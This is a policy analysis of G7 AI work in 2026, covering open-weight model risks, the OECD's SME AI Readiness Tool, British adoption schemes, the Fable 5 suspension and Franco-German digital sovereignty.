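The main argument against releasing weights is that the developer loses control of them. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for misuse, block a customer or improve its safeguards, but it has much less power to do so once the weights are public, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the growing hacking skills of open models pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3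 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The same institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. This gives defenders less time to prepare before a new capability is available to everyone. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 while its weights were still due for release.

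Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report from October 2026 that a model with public weights turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Small firms have particular reason to worry, even if they don't use AI themselves, because many have nobody whose job is to install updates promptly.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need the same skills. Moonshot argues that public weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia signed an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. According to Mint, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI said they broadly supported open models but saw trade-offs, including possible misuse in cyber or biological attacks.

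Both sides accept that the same model can help attackers and defenders, but they disagree about who benefits first. A large bank can use a new model to find and repair its security weaknesses within days, but a twelve-person firm has to wait for its software suppliers to make the repairs. The case for openness is therefore strongest for ordinary business abilities, such as reading invoices, and weakest for advanced hacking skills.

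Moonshot tried to separate the two when it built K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming. The company said it did not want to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor.

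The method therefore reduced the risk but did not remove it. People who have the weights can also train the model further on their own material, and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot took out. Moonshot's competitors also don't have to show the same restraint. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to IT之家.

### What the ministers wrote about risk

The ministers left the study of risks to future work, which is to cover the risks of AI "that is not fully open", such as malicious use, security vulnerabilities and problems of accountability. They had no reason to leave fully open models out of a study of misuse. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs its weights, and a fully open model provides those as readily as one with a restrictive licence. It also provides the training code and data, which make the model easier to alter.

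The wording makes more sense for accountability. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, advises caution about models whose origins nobody can fully examine, because "we might not know what's in there". Kimi K3 is an example. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in Paris, has accused its developer, Moonshot, of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. According to NVIDIA's page for K3, the model's documentation does not disclose the training datasets, so a business that uses the model cannot check the accusation.

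The labels do not measure safety. If Moonshot had released the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro under the same licence, that version would also have been Weights Available AI.

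## The Readiness Tool for small firms

The G7 SME AI Readiness Tool is the ministers' questionnaire for firms that might use AI. The OECD designed it for owners and managers at every stage of AI adoption, including those who have never used the technology, and says it requires no technical expertise.

### Eighteen questions in five minutes

The questionnaire has six blocks: firm profile, foundations, AI complexity, AI scope, AI readiness, and barriers and support needs. The blocks on foundations, complexity and scope closely match the three dimensions of the OECD taxonomy, with "foundations" corresponding to digital maturity. The readiness block adds staff skills and risk management.

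The version online in late October 2026 had 18 questions. The OECD estimates that it takes five minutes, or about 17 seconds per question, which is too little time to ask a colleague. The tool also covers some topics only briefly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that it would help firms identify where their workforce needs to know more, but only one question is under the heading "Your team".

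The tool processes all answers in the owner's browser, and the OECD says it neither collects nor stores them. Owners can therefore admit to weak passwords or a failed software project without worrying about who will read it. But the OECD cannot learn from the answers what kinds of firms use the tool or what profiles they get. The ministers wanted a "comparable" assessment, but a furniture maker cannot use the tool to compare itself with other furniture makers, only with the taxonomy.

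World Trade Centre Toronto, which has a similar questionnaire, did keep the answers. Its *Canadian SMEs Are Doing AI Adoption Backwards* reports that 45 firms scored an average of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 3. Of the nine capabilities, they scored highest on data, at 1.06. The group is too small to represent Canadian business, but participants at least learn how other firms did.

### What the owner gets back

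The results page starts with the firm's profile and a summary of its position on three dimensions. The OECD says it does not rate these positions as good or bad. A scorecard follows, with the reassurance that a low score "is not a bad result". The page then lists the firm's main barriers and its priorities for support, but owners learn little from these two lists because they have just ticked the same items themselves.

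The list of public support programmes in the firm's country is probably the most useful part of the tool. The OECD compiles it from its Policy Navigator, a database of public AI policies, and from additional research. As of May 2026, G7 governments had given the list only a "preliminary validation", and the OECD warns that it may be incomplete, inaccurate or out of date.

Lists of support schemes go out of date quickly. When the UK government decided to close a software voucher scheme, it gave businesses less than two months to apply, according to its *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow*. An owner relying on a six-month-old list could have spent time applying for a scheme that no longer existed.

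The OECD sensibly distinguishes between programmes that businesses can apply for and wider policy initiatives. The G7's December 2025 list of national measures mixed the two. Under Germany, for example, it included both CRAI, which helps small firms develop AI-based business models, and FAIR Forward, which a German shopkeeper can't use because it teaches AI skills in developing countries.

The OECD does not appear to have published the rule that turns the answers into a profile. Owners who disagree with their profile in the Readiness Tool therefore cannot look up which answer was responsible. The calculation runs in the browser, so a programmer could probably work it out from the page's code, but few small firms would go to that trouble. The OECD was more open about the scoring in its D4SME survey. Bianchini and colleagues explained that a firm's digital security measures could earn up to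 13 points, and gave the number of points needed for each level.

### An invented furniture maker

Suppose a furniture maker near Milan has 12 employees. Both the firm and its answers are invented.

| Block | What the questions cover | The furniture maker's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm profile | Country, sector and other basic characteristics | Italy, manufacturing, 12 employees |
| Foundations | Digital tools, technical staff, investment, data, cybersecurity | Email, accounting software, a design program and a website; no IT specialist; little money set aside; many orders on paper; passwords and antivirus software |
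| AI complexity | The stage of adoption and the kinds of AI | Already uses AI, but only a public chatbot |
| AI scope | How much of the business uses AI, and for what | One salesperson, for product descriptions and emails to German customers |
| AI readiness | Staff skills, risks such as errors and data privacy, how the firm manages its use of AI | One self-taught user, no review of risks, no rules |
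| Barriers and support needs | Obstacles, and up to three preferred kinds of public support | Cost and lack of time; wants funding, training and advice |

This firm has one simple tool and one user, so it is an AI Novice under the OECD taxonomy. With the support the OECD recommends for Novices, the salesperson might take a short course, an adviser might suggest drafting quotations with the chatbot, and a small grant might pay for a trial of software that reads the paper orders. The firm is fairly typical of its sector. Manufacturers use AI less because of old systems, limited digital maturity and a lack of in-house expertise, according to the G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025).

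The owner would still have to read each programme's conditions and apply. The OECD matches programmes to a firm's profile and country, although the ministers wrote that firms' needs also differ by region and sector. In the D4SME survey, 13% of firms that had received no public support for digitalisation said the application process was too complex, and 12% said the available schemes did not suit their needs.

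Now suppose the accountant and the designer start using the same chatbot. The firm's sales, accounts and design departments are each one person, and all three share an office. If the owner reports use across several departments, they might get the Optimiser profile and a list that favours subsidies for pre-approved tools. They would probably remain a Novice if they thought of it as three people trying out a chatbot.

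The D4SME survey hints at where the OECD separates narrow from wide use of AI. Bianchini and colleagues sorted firms by the most advanced kind of AI they used and how widely they used it. About 19% of AI users applied it across multiple functions or the whole business, and Optimisers and Champions together also made up about 19%, so use in a single department seems to have counted as narrow. The Readiness Tool may have a different rule because it has many more questions.

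How the tool classifies firms that don't use AI is less clear. The OECD invites them to take the questionnaire, but the taxonomy covers only adopters, and the results page offers everyone the same four profiles. A carpenter who has never used a chatbot presumably becomes a Novice too, despite needing different help from the furniture maker's salesperson.

The tool also measures how ready a firm is for AI, not whether AI would be worth the money. Judging by their descriptions, none of the six blocks covers the problem an owner wants to solve, even if it is the firm's most expensive one, as wasted timber might be for the furniture maker. The results page offers examples of how firms with each profile use AI, which may give the owner ideas, but two Novices, such as a furniture maker and a coffee roaster, can have little else in common.

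### How well owners know their own firms

Every result depends on one person's answers, and some owners will be wrong about their own systems. In the D4SME survey, 34% of firms said they had a firewall or a virtual private network, which encrypts internet traffic. Bianchini and colleagues suspected that other firms had this protection without knowing it. Owners can miss AI just as easily. The furniture maker's design program may already include AI features, and employees may use a chatbot on their own phones without telling anyone.

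Owners can also overrate their firms. An owner who has never heard of a security review, and whose computers have caused no trouble so far, may honestly describe them as safe. Of the surveyed firms, 46% had minimal security measures or none, and 22% had suffered a breach.

Owners have little reason to lie because their answers are private, but that would change if a bank or grant office started asking for the results. The OECD describes the results as indicative, not an official assessment, so lenders should not use them to decide who gets a loan. A furniture maker can use them as a checklist for a conversation with an adviser or software supplier, which would soon reveal any wrong answers.

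The OECD could test the tool's accuracy by sending advisers to a few dozen firms and comparing their judgement with the owners' answers. It does not appear to have published such a test, but it asks users to comment on the questions and the results.

### Still a pilot

On 27 October 2026, five months after the Paris meeting, the tool still had a banner describing it as a pilot version "for testing purposes only". It was available only in English, so a French owner could not yet complete it in French, although France had commissioned it, and the invented furniture maker could not have completed it in Italian. No finished version appears to have come out by early December.

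The G7 AI Training Hub, which was meant to house the tool, is also missing. The G7 digital ministers prematurely described it in their declaration as already "created". Twelve days after the Paris meeting, the labour ministers of the G7 (2026) announced in a communiqué from Geneva that they "will establish" the Hub, with the OECD as its host.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Minister Hajdu strengthens Canada's partnerships with Employment Ministers at the G7* (2026) lists the Hub first among the year's key outcomes. The labour ministers set no opening date and did not mention small firms or the Readiness Tool. By early December, there was no public sign that the Hub had opened. France's presidency ends on 31 December, but the OECD could open the site after that.

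According to the G7 communiqué, the Hub is to provide an overview of public and private AI training programmes across the member countries. An owner who discovered a lack of skills through the questionnaire could then look for a course on the same site. For now the tool is available only on the OECD's website. Firms can still use it there, but the delay in adding it to the Hub deprives it of important publicity.

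### Do small firms lack information?

A questionnaire can give owners information, but not the money for software or the time for training. Costs and lack of time were the main obstacles in the D4SME survey, where 23% of firms named the cost of training and only 13% had difficulty with digital regulation.

The OECD's latest report on the digital economy also finds that limited access to finance, digital infrastructure and specialised skills holds smaller businesses back, as summarised in WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). Firms struggle to fit AI into their existing systems and are unsure about the law. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, recommended wider access to cloud services, targeted support for AI, and open standards. He did not recommend a diagnostic questionnaire in that statement.

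Many owners lack information about public support, which is a good reason for the tool to list programmes but a weaker reason for it to include the profile. But 21% of the D4SME firms that had received no support knew about the programmes and saw no need to apply, and listing the programmes will not change that.

In the survey, 56% of owners who do not use AI disagreed that they risked falling behind competitors if they did not use it more. These owners are unlikely to look for a test of their AI readiness unless someone they trust, such as an accountant or a trade association, sends them to it. Without such referrals, the tool will tend to attract people who are already interested.

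### What happened to Help to Grow: Digital

Britain has tried a more generous version of the same idea. Help to Grow: Digital opened in January 2022 with a budget of £296 million and a target of 100,000 small and medium-sized firms by March 2025. It offered a voucher for half the price of new software, up to £5,000, and a website with advice, product comparisons and a self-assessment. Firms answered questions about their needs and digital capabilities, and received a page of suitable learning materials.

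The scheme closed to applications after about a year. RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) reports 1,507 applications, of which 130 were ineligible. The government issued 1,377 vouchers, and firms redeemed 830. Officials had identified about 500,000 eligible businesses, so applications amounted to roughly 0.3% of that number.

The scheme had spent about £31.4 million by the time it closed, according to the UK government's *Help to Grow Digital Correction PQ191588* (2024), a letter correcting an earlier answer to Parliament. That is nearly £38,000 for each redeemed voucher. Even if every firm that redeemed a voucher had claimed the full £5,000, the discounts would have cost only £4.2 million, so most of the money went elsewhere. Some of that other spending would have been good value if 100,000 firms had taken part.

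RSM UK Consulting found that many firms had never heard of the scheme. Among those that had, the most common source was the software companies taking part (27%). Firms could choose from only two categories of software at first, and three later. Many of the firms that redeemed vouchers already knew which technology they needed, although the government had wanted to reach firms that did not.

The few who tried the self-assessment generally liked it. About a third of the applicants surveyed (34%) used the learning materials. Of those, 76% were satisfied with the diagnostic tools, but only 47% said the website had made them more confident about introducing new technology.

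The discount seems to have mattered more. In a follow-up survey, 75% of respondents said they would not have bought the software without it, and 60% reported saving time. But only 106 firms responded, a rate of 9%, and satisfied customers were probably more likely to answer. RSM UK Consulting had planned to compare participants with similar firms outside the scheme, but dropped the comparison when the scheme closed early. The evaluation therefore cannot show how many firms would have bought software anyway.

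The Readiness Tool is a free questionnaire, much less ambitious than a voucher scheme, and it would waste far less money if few firms used it. But owners are just as hard to reach, and the tool doesn't offer £5,000 to attract them.

### Would advice work better?

A second British project tested online guidance without a discount. Be the Business, which helps British firms raise their productivity, had built a website with checklists, case studies and action plans for choosing software. Managers at Lloyds Bank were to recommend it to their business customers by email and discuss it with them for about ten minutes during a routine call.

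The researchers wanted to run a randomised trial, in which chance decides which firms get help, so that any later difference between the groups is probably due to the help. They needed at least 100 bank managers and 500 firms for the full design, but recruited 43 managers and 160 firms and had to abandon the trial, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Be the Business Digital* (2022).

Instead, they compared the bank's customers before and after the project, and compared them with firms recruited elsewhere. Adoption did not improve, and some results were significantly worse than before. The Behavioural Insights Team does not believe the website did harm. The firms in the comparison group were very different from the bank's customers, and the project took place during the pandemic, when many businesses were changing their technology for other reasons.

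The low take-up is more informative than the results on adoption. Only 10% of the firms that were offered the website said they had used it, and just under a quarter had discussed technology with their bank manager. Even if the website had raised adoption among its users by 20 percentage points, the average for the whole group would have risen by only two, which is too little for a study of this size to detect.

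The Behavioural Insights Team concluded that self-guided learning material may not be enough to get many owners to adopt software. It advised against expanding the programme without fundamental changes, and suggested adding specialised one-to-one support. It also thought light, general guidance suited small or new businesses better than the larger firms in the study, most of which probably had annual sales of several million pounds. The Readiness Tool may therefore do somewhat better among very small firms.

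RSM UK Consulting also recommended one-to-one advice, after many firms said they needed help introducing their software. Neither evaluation measured whether such advice works. Help to Grow: Digital had planned to offer it but closed first, and the bank managers in the Lloyds project were not technology specialists.

Scottish experience suggests that small firms may need money as well as personal advice. O'Herlihy & Co.'s *DSBEP Review Final Report* describes Digital Boost, a programme that included one-to-one support and showed firms which areas they needed to address. Firms found this extremely valuable, but it was "not always enough for them to take action", because the programme gave them no money to make the changes. The reviewers thought it would have made more sense to diagnose firms' needs first and then offer vouchers. For the furniture maker, this would mean an adviser's visit followed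 by money for the software they had chosen together.

The Japanese answers to the D4SME survey provide some indirect evidence. Firms that used structured training or taught one another tended to be more digitally mature, while those that relied on online resources or on friends and family showed no clear advantage. Firms where staff initiated digitalisation were clearly more likely to use AI, but those that left it to outside experts were not. These are correlations, so they do not prove that training works or that consultants are ineffective.

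A randomised trial of the Readiness Tool would be easy to design. Governments could send the link to a random half of a few thousand small firms and, a year later, survey both halves about their use of AI. Persuading the firms to answer would be harder. In the Lloyds project's pilot, only two of the ten invited firms completed the first survey.

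## June to December 2026: what governments did next

The G7's leaders met at Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June 2026, just over two weeks after their digital ministers. The leaders' backing would have given the ministers' work on AI adoption more weight. At Kananaskis a year earlier, the leaders had issued a statement devoted to AI and singled out small firms in it.

### Nine texts at Évian

Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted, none of which was devoted to AI. They cover geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, development partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online.

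The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the natural place to address AI adoption, has one paragraph on AI. The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They also ask the G7's cyber experts to share more information about frontier models, the most capable ones. The paragraph does not mention small firms or open models.

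Two other texts cover related subjects. The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) discusses AI only in connection with children, for example by asking chatbot providers for safe default settings. The G7's *Leaders' declaration on mutually beneficial international partnerships* (2026) promises to promote resilient digital infrastructure in partner countries but doesn't mention AI.

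At Évian, the leaders did take up one result of the Paris meeting, the ministers' common principles for protecting minors online. They welcomed the principles and asked the ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of the year. In these three texts, they made no such request about the ministers' work on AI adoption, the Vision and the Readiness Tool.

Digital subjects as a whole took up less of the leaders' attention than in 2025. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) counts 47% of the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis as digital and reports a lower share at Évian, mainly because wars and economic troubles filled the texts. Bitter argues that the substance of the digital commitments made up for their reduced quantity, and cites an agreement on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models.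 But that wording comes from the call on minors and concerns only the effects of AI on children's safety.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The AI talks at Évian were mostly about access to American models. On 12 June, the American developer Anthropic received a US government export control order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

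Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The government had cited national security without giving details, and Anthropic believed that officials thought they had learned of a way around the safeguards.

Other G7 members were alarmed at how easily Washington could cut them off. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Macron accepted that advanced models carry security risks but called the American decision "a bad thing" in some respects (Financial Express,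 *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*).

On 17 June the G7 leaders had a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smaller developers also attended, including Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Sakana AI from Japan. The theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. The leaders' reported remarks were about frontier models, security and dependence, although the theme could also have covered small firms.

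The Europeans wanted both access to American models and independence from them. According to Reuters, Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, told reporters that all countries should have access to the new technology's potential and that Europe had the will to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. Two weeks earlier, her Commission had proposed measures to reduce dependence on American technology.

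Washington lifted the restrictions late on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, after a suspension of less than three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". Sobhan notes that OpenAI had also been asked to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners.

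### Access for "trusted partners"

At Évian the leaders discussed a way round the American restrictions. The United States would let "trusted partners" (countries or companies) use advanced American models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Macron announced that ministers would meet in September to finish work on a wider platform where democracies could agree on common standards for frontier models. In mid-July Bitter still described the partner scheme as a reported initiative, on which Macron expected progress within weeks.

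Such a scheme would do little for small firms directly. A government choosing partners for cyber defence would pick security agencies, banks and large technology companies long before a bookkeeping firm with twelve employees. The firm might benefit if its bank or software supplier were chosen, because their systems would be safer, but it would still need its own AI model for processing invoices.

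The scheme also gives trusted partners access only with a government's approval, which the government can withdraw. Open weights work the opposite way, because anyone can download them without permission, including people no government would approve.

### What the suspension meant for open models

The episode supported one of the main arguments for public weights, which is that nobody can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded. The order reached Anthropic shortly before midnight in Paris. If the bookkeeping firm's software supplier had built its invoicing program on Fable 5 alone, the program would have stopped working that weekend. It would have kept working if the supplier had used an open model on its own machine.

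But the supplier could also have protected itself without an open model. Sorting invoices does not require the strongest model, and Anthropic's weaker ones were still running. A program that can switch between closed models from several companies would also have kept working that weekend, although a wider American order could have affected all of them at once.

Open models were an imperfect substitute for organisations that did need the strongest models, because they were still some months behind. A bank using Mythos 5 to search its software for security flaws would have had to accept a weaker tool if it switched to an open model.

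A government also keeps some influence over models with public weights. If it can restrict access to a closed model, it could in principle forbid a developer to publish its next set of weights, or order the cloud companies under its control to stop serving foreign customers. Many small firms would run an open model through such a company, so they would lose access even while the weights stayed public.

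Carney's call to diversify is compatible with open models, but his argument was about depending on too few suppliers. Another of the leaders' concerns counts against openness. Macron told the press that democracies must keep frontier models out of the hands of authoritarian regimes, which they cannot do if anyone can download the models. His own government had promoted openness in Paris less than three weeks before. The two positions are consistent only if developers publish the weights of ordinary business models and keep the most dangerous models closed.

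### The Franco-German definition of digital sovereignty

On the last day of the summit, Anne Le Hénanff and Karsten Wildberger, the French and German digital ministers, presented a joint definition of digital sovereignty at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. A task force from the German digital ministry (BMDS), the German chancellery and the French economy ministry's enterprise directorate had written it. The full text is in BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026).

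The two governments define digital sovereignty as the ability to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technology independently and securely. This ability is meant to let the EU, a state, a public body or a private organisation make the final decisions about its own activities. The governments divide it into six dimensions, each with its own criteria.

| Dimension | Example of a criterion |
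|---|---|
| Enforcing one's own rules | The supplier's top holding company has its head office in the EU or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country |
| Designing and using technology | Users can help to develop it, especially through open source |
| Creating economic value | Important research, engineering and support staff work in the EU |
| Protecting data | Safeguards against foreign laws that reach data in Europe |
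| Changing suppliers | Modular systems, open interfaces and a plan for leaving |
| Resilient infrastructure | Enough data centres and computing power in EU countries |

Open source comes up under three of these dimensions. France and Germany value open source standards because they make technologies interchangeable, and open source development because users can take part in it. They use their strongest wording about changing suppliers, where they say open source solutions "can and should play an important role". BMDS went further in its press release than the governments did in the paper, saying that in practice the definition means, among other things, the "consistent use" of open source solutions.

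The definition does not settle the choice between a Chinese open model and a closed French one, since each does well on a different dimension. The two governments write that strengths in one dimension can make up for weaknesses in another, "depending on the context", and that requirements should be stricter where risks are higher. They give no weights or minimum scores, so two buyers could apply the criteria to the same two models and reach opposite results.

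Private companies can ignore the definition. It is legally non-binding, commits no public money, and explicitly sets no conditions for private purchasing. France and Germany offer it to companies as a toolbox for examining their own dependencies. A small firm could get some use from the questions about leaving a supplier, but the criteria also cover the ownership of every subcontractor, which a small firm can hardly investigate.

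Wildberger called stronger digital sovereignty the geopolitical imperative of the hour and said Europe must stop standing in its own way. He wanted as many EU countries as possible to support the definition, and future EU legislation to include it. If he succeeds, criteria that are voluntary today could begin to affect which products public bodies buy, and so which products are worth developing for suppliers.

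Le Hénanff said the first results of a partnership between Mistral and SAP, the German business software company, show that sovereign European AI can meet the needs of administrations and companies. Her example was about where the suppliers come from, and she did not mention whether their models were open, although she had earlier argued that open source would make France more sovereign.

The French open source industry was only partly satisfied. CNLL, an association of French open source businesses, had campaigned for some of the same ideas for at least eighteen months. In *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, its co-president Stéfane Fermigier (2026) welcomes the recognition that sovereignty concerns everyone, including private organisations, and not only the state. But he writes that the two governments left other points out completely.

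The ministers also relaunched a Franco-German forum to continue the work. The two digital ministries coordinate the forum, which brings together companies, researchers and officials, according to BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026). One of its first tasks is a joint catalogue of sovereign digital products. A small firm would find a list of products it can buy more useful than the six dimensions, provided that someone keeps the list up to date.

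### Wildberger in November

Wildberger returned to the subject at Germany's annual digital summit in Berlin, which opened on 2 November with more than 1,000 guests. He said he took the risks of AI seriously but thought the greatest risk was moving too slowly and deciding nothing, because Germany would then become more dependent and miss chances for growth. Deutschlandfunk (2026) quotes him as saying that Germany and Europe needed successful AI companies and technologies of their own.

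In a television interview at the summit, he said that sovereignty could not mean rejecting others and doing everything alone, and that Europe would have to keep working with American companies as long as its data were safe and it kept control. For him, sovereignty meant above all "freedom of choice", the ability to decide which product to use (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026). He said Europe had competed too little in cloud services and chips over the past 15 years, and he did not want that to happen again with AI.

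Wildberger had said something similar a year earlier, so the June crisis does not seem to have changed his mind much. His idea of sovereignty suits small firms better than the head-office criterion in his own paper. A firm with little money needs to be able to leave an expensive or unreliable supplier, wherever that supplier is based. Open models make this easier, although he did not say so in these remarks.

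### The ministers' second meeting

The G7's digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with Le Hénanff as host. According to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), their subjects were AI security and the protection of minors. Both were among the four parts of the May declaration, but AI adoption was not on the agenda.

France issued a chair's statement on AI security, which commits the other governments less than a declaration they all adopt. The statement begins with the benefits of AI, including higher productivity, better public services and progress in science and medicine, but most of it is about the risks of frontier models. These include cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The ministers discussed what developers could do about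 these risks both before and after a model goes on the market.

For open models, the stages before release matter most because a developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. In the Vision, the ministers had left the risks of openness to future work, and the October meeting would have been a good time to start. According to 春夏冬, they discussed frontier models there without treating open ones separately.

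The ministers also considered creating a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious, fast-moving events. Four separate G7 groups deal with parts of the problem, one each for the digital ministries, the cybersecurity agencies, the financial authorities and the foreign ministries. The dispute over Fable 5 would have concerned most of them at once. The ministers did not decide to create the new group.

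Japan's minister wanted the Hiroshima AI Process to respond quickly to new risks. By October, 31 organisations had joined the process's revised reporting scheme, up from 19 in the first round in 2025. Noriko Horiuchi had hoped in Paris that the revised form would bring in more small firms, but with only 31 participants worldwide, the scheme cannot have reached many. The number of Japanese participants stayed at seven.

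Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the discussion on minors. France proposed an international scientific platform, to be developed with the World Health Organization, on the risks that digital technology poses to minors. Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister, supported the aim but wanted to know more about the platform's funding, governance and prospects, according to Teleborsa's *G7, proposta una piattaforma internazionale per tutelare i minori dai rischi digitali*. The leaders' request at Évian probably helps explain why the discussion on minors made progress while AI adoption did not come up.

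### Competition in what AI needs

On 4 December, France's competition authority (the Autorité de la concurrence) and the economy ministry's competition and consumer directorate hosted the summit on competition in AI inputs that the G7 ministers had welcomed in May.

Competition law, unlike a shared vocabulary, can be enforced. Competition authorities can investigate companies, fine them and oppose mergers, although each acts under its own law and a summit cannot open a case. Their work matters even to firms that use open models. The bookkeeping firm's supplier may be able to download a model for free, but if only a few cloud companies rent out suitable machines, those companies largely determine what it pays to run the model. The supplier is in a still weaker position if the company it rents from also sells a competing closed model.

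### The Vision after May and the American presidency

France and Germany had an early chance to use the Vision when they published their definition 19 days after the Paris meeting, but its passages on open source contain none of the Vision's four labels. The omission is understandable for ordinary software, which has its own long-established definition of open source, but it leaves a gap for AI models. An official who applied the Franco-German criteria to Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to decide whether a model with public weights and a restrictive licence counts as open source, a question the Vision answers.

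The chair's statement from the October meeting names existing work that the G7 could build on, including the Hiroshima reporting scheme, an OECD working group on AI governance and the international standards bodies. The Vision is not among the examples, though it was less relevant to a discussion of security than to the Franco-German paper.

The matters left open at the October meeting, including the high-level group, will pass to the United States when it takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, unless France settles them in the last weeks of 2026. The Readiness Tool needs little from the United States because the OECD runs it.

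The Vision is more vulnerable to a change of presidency. No organisation is responsible for promoting or updating it, and the American government has less reason than the French one to do so. Labels that reward openness would often favour Chinese developers, since all their models in RedMonk's survey had public weights. But Meta and Nvidia have a commercial interest in open models.
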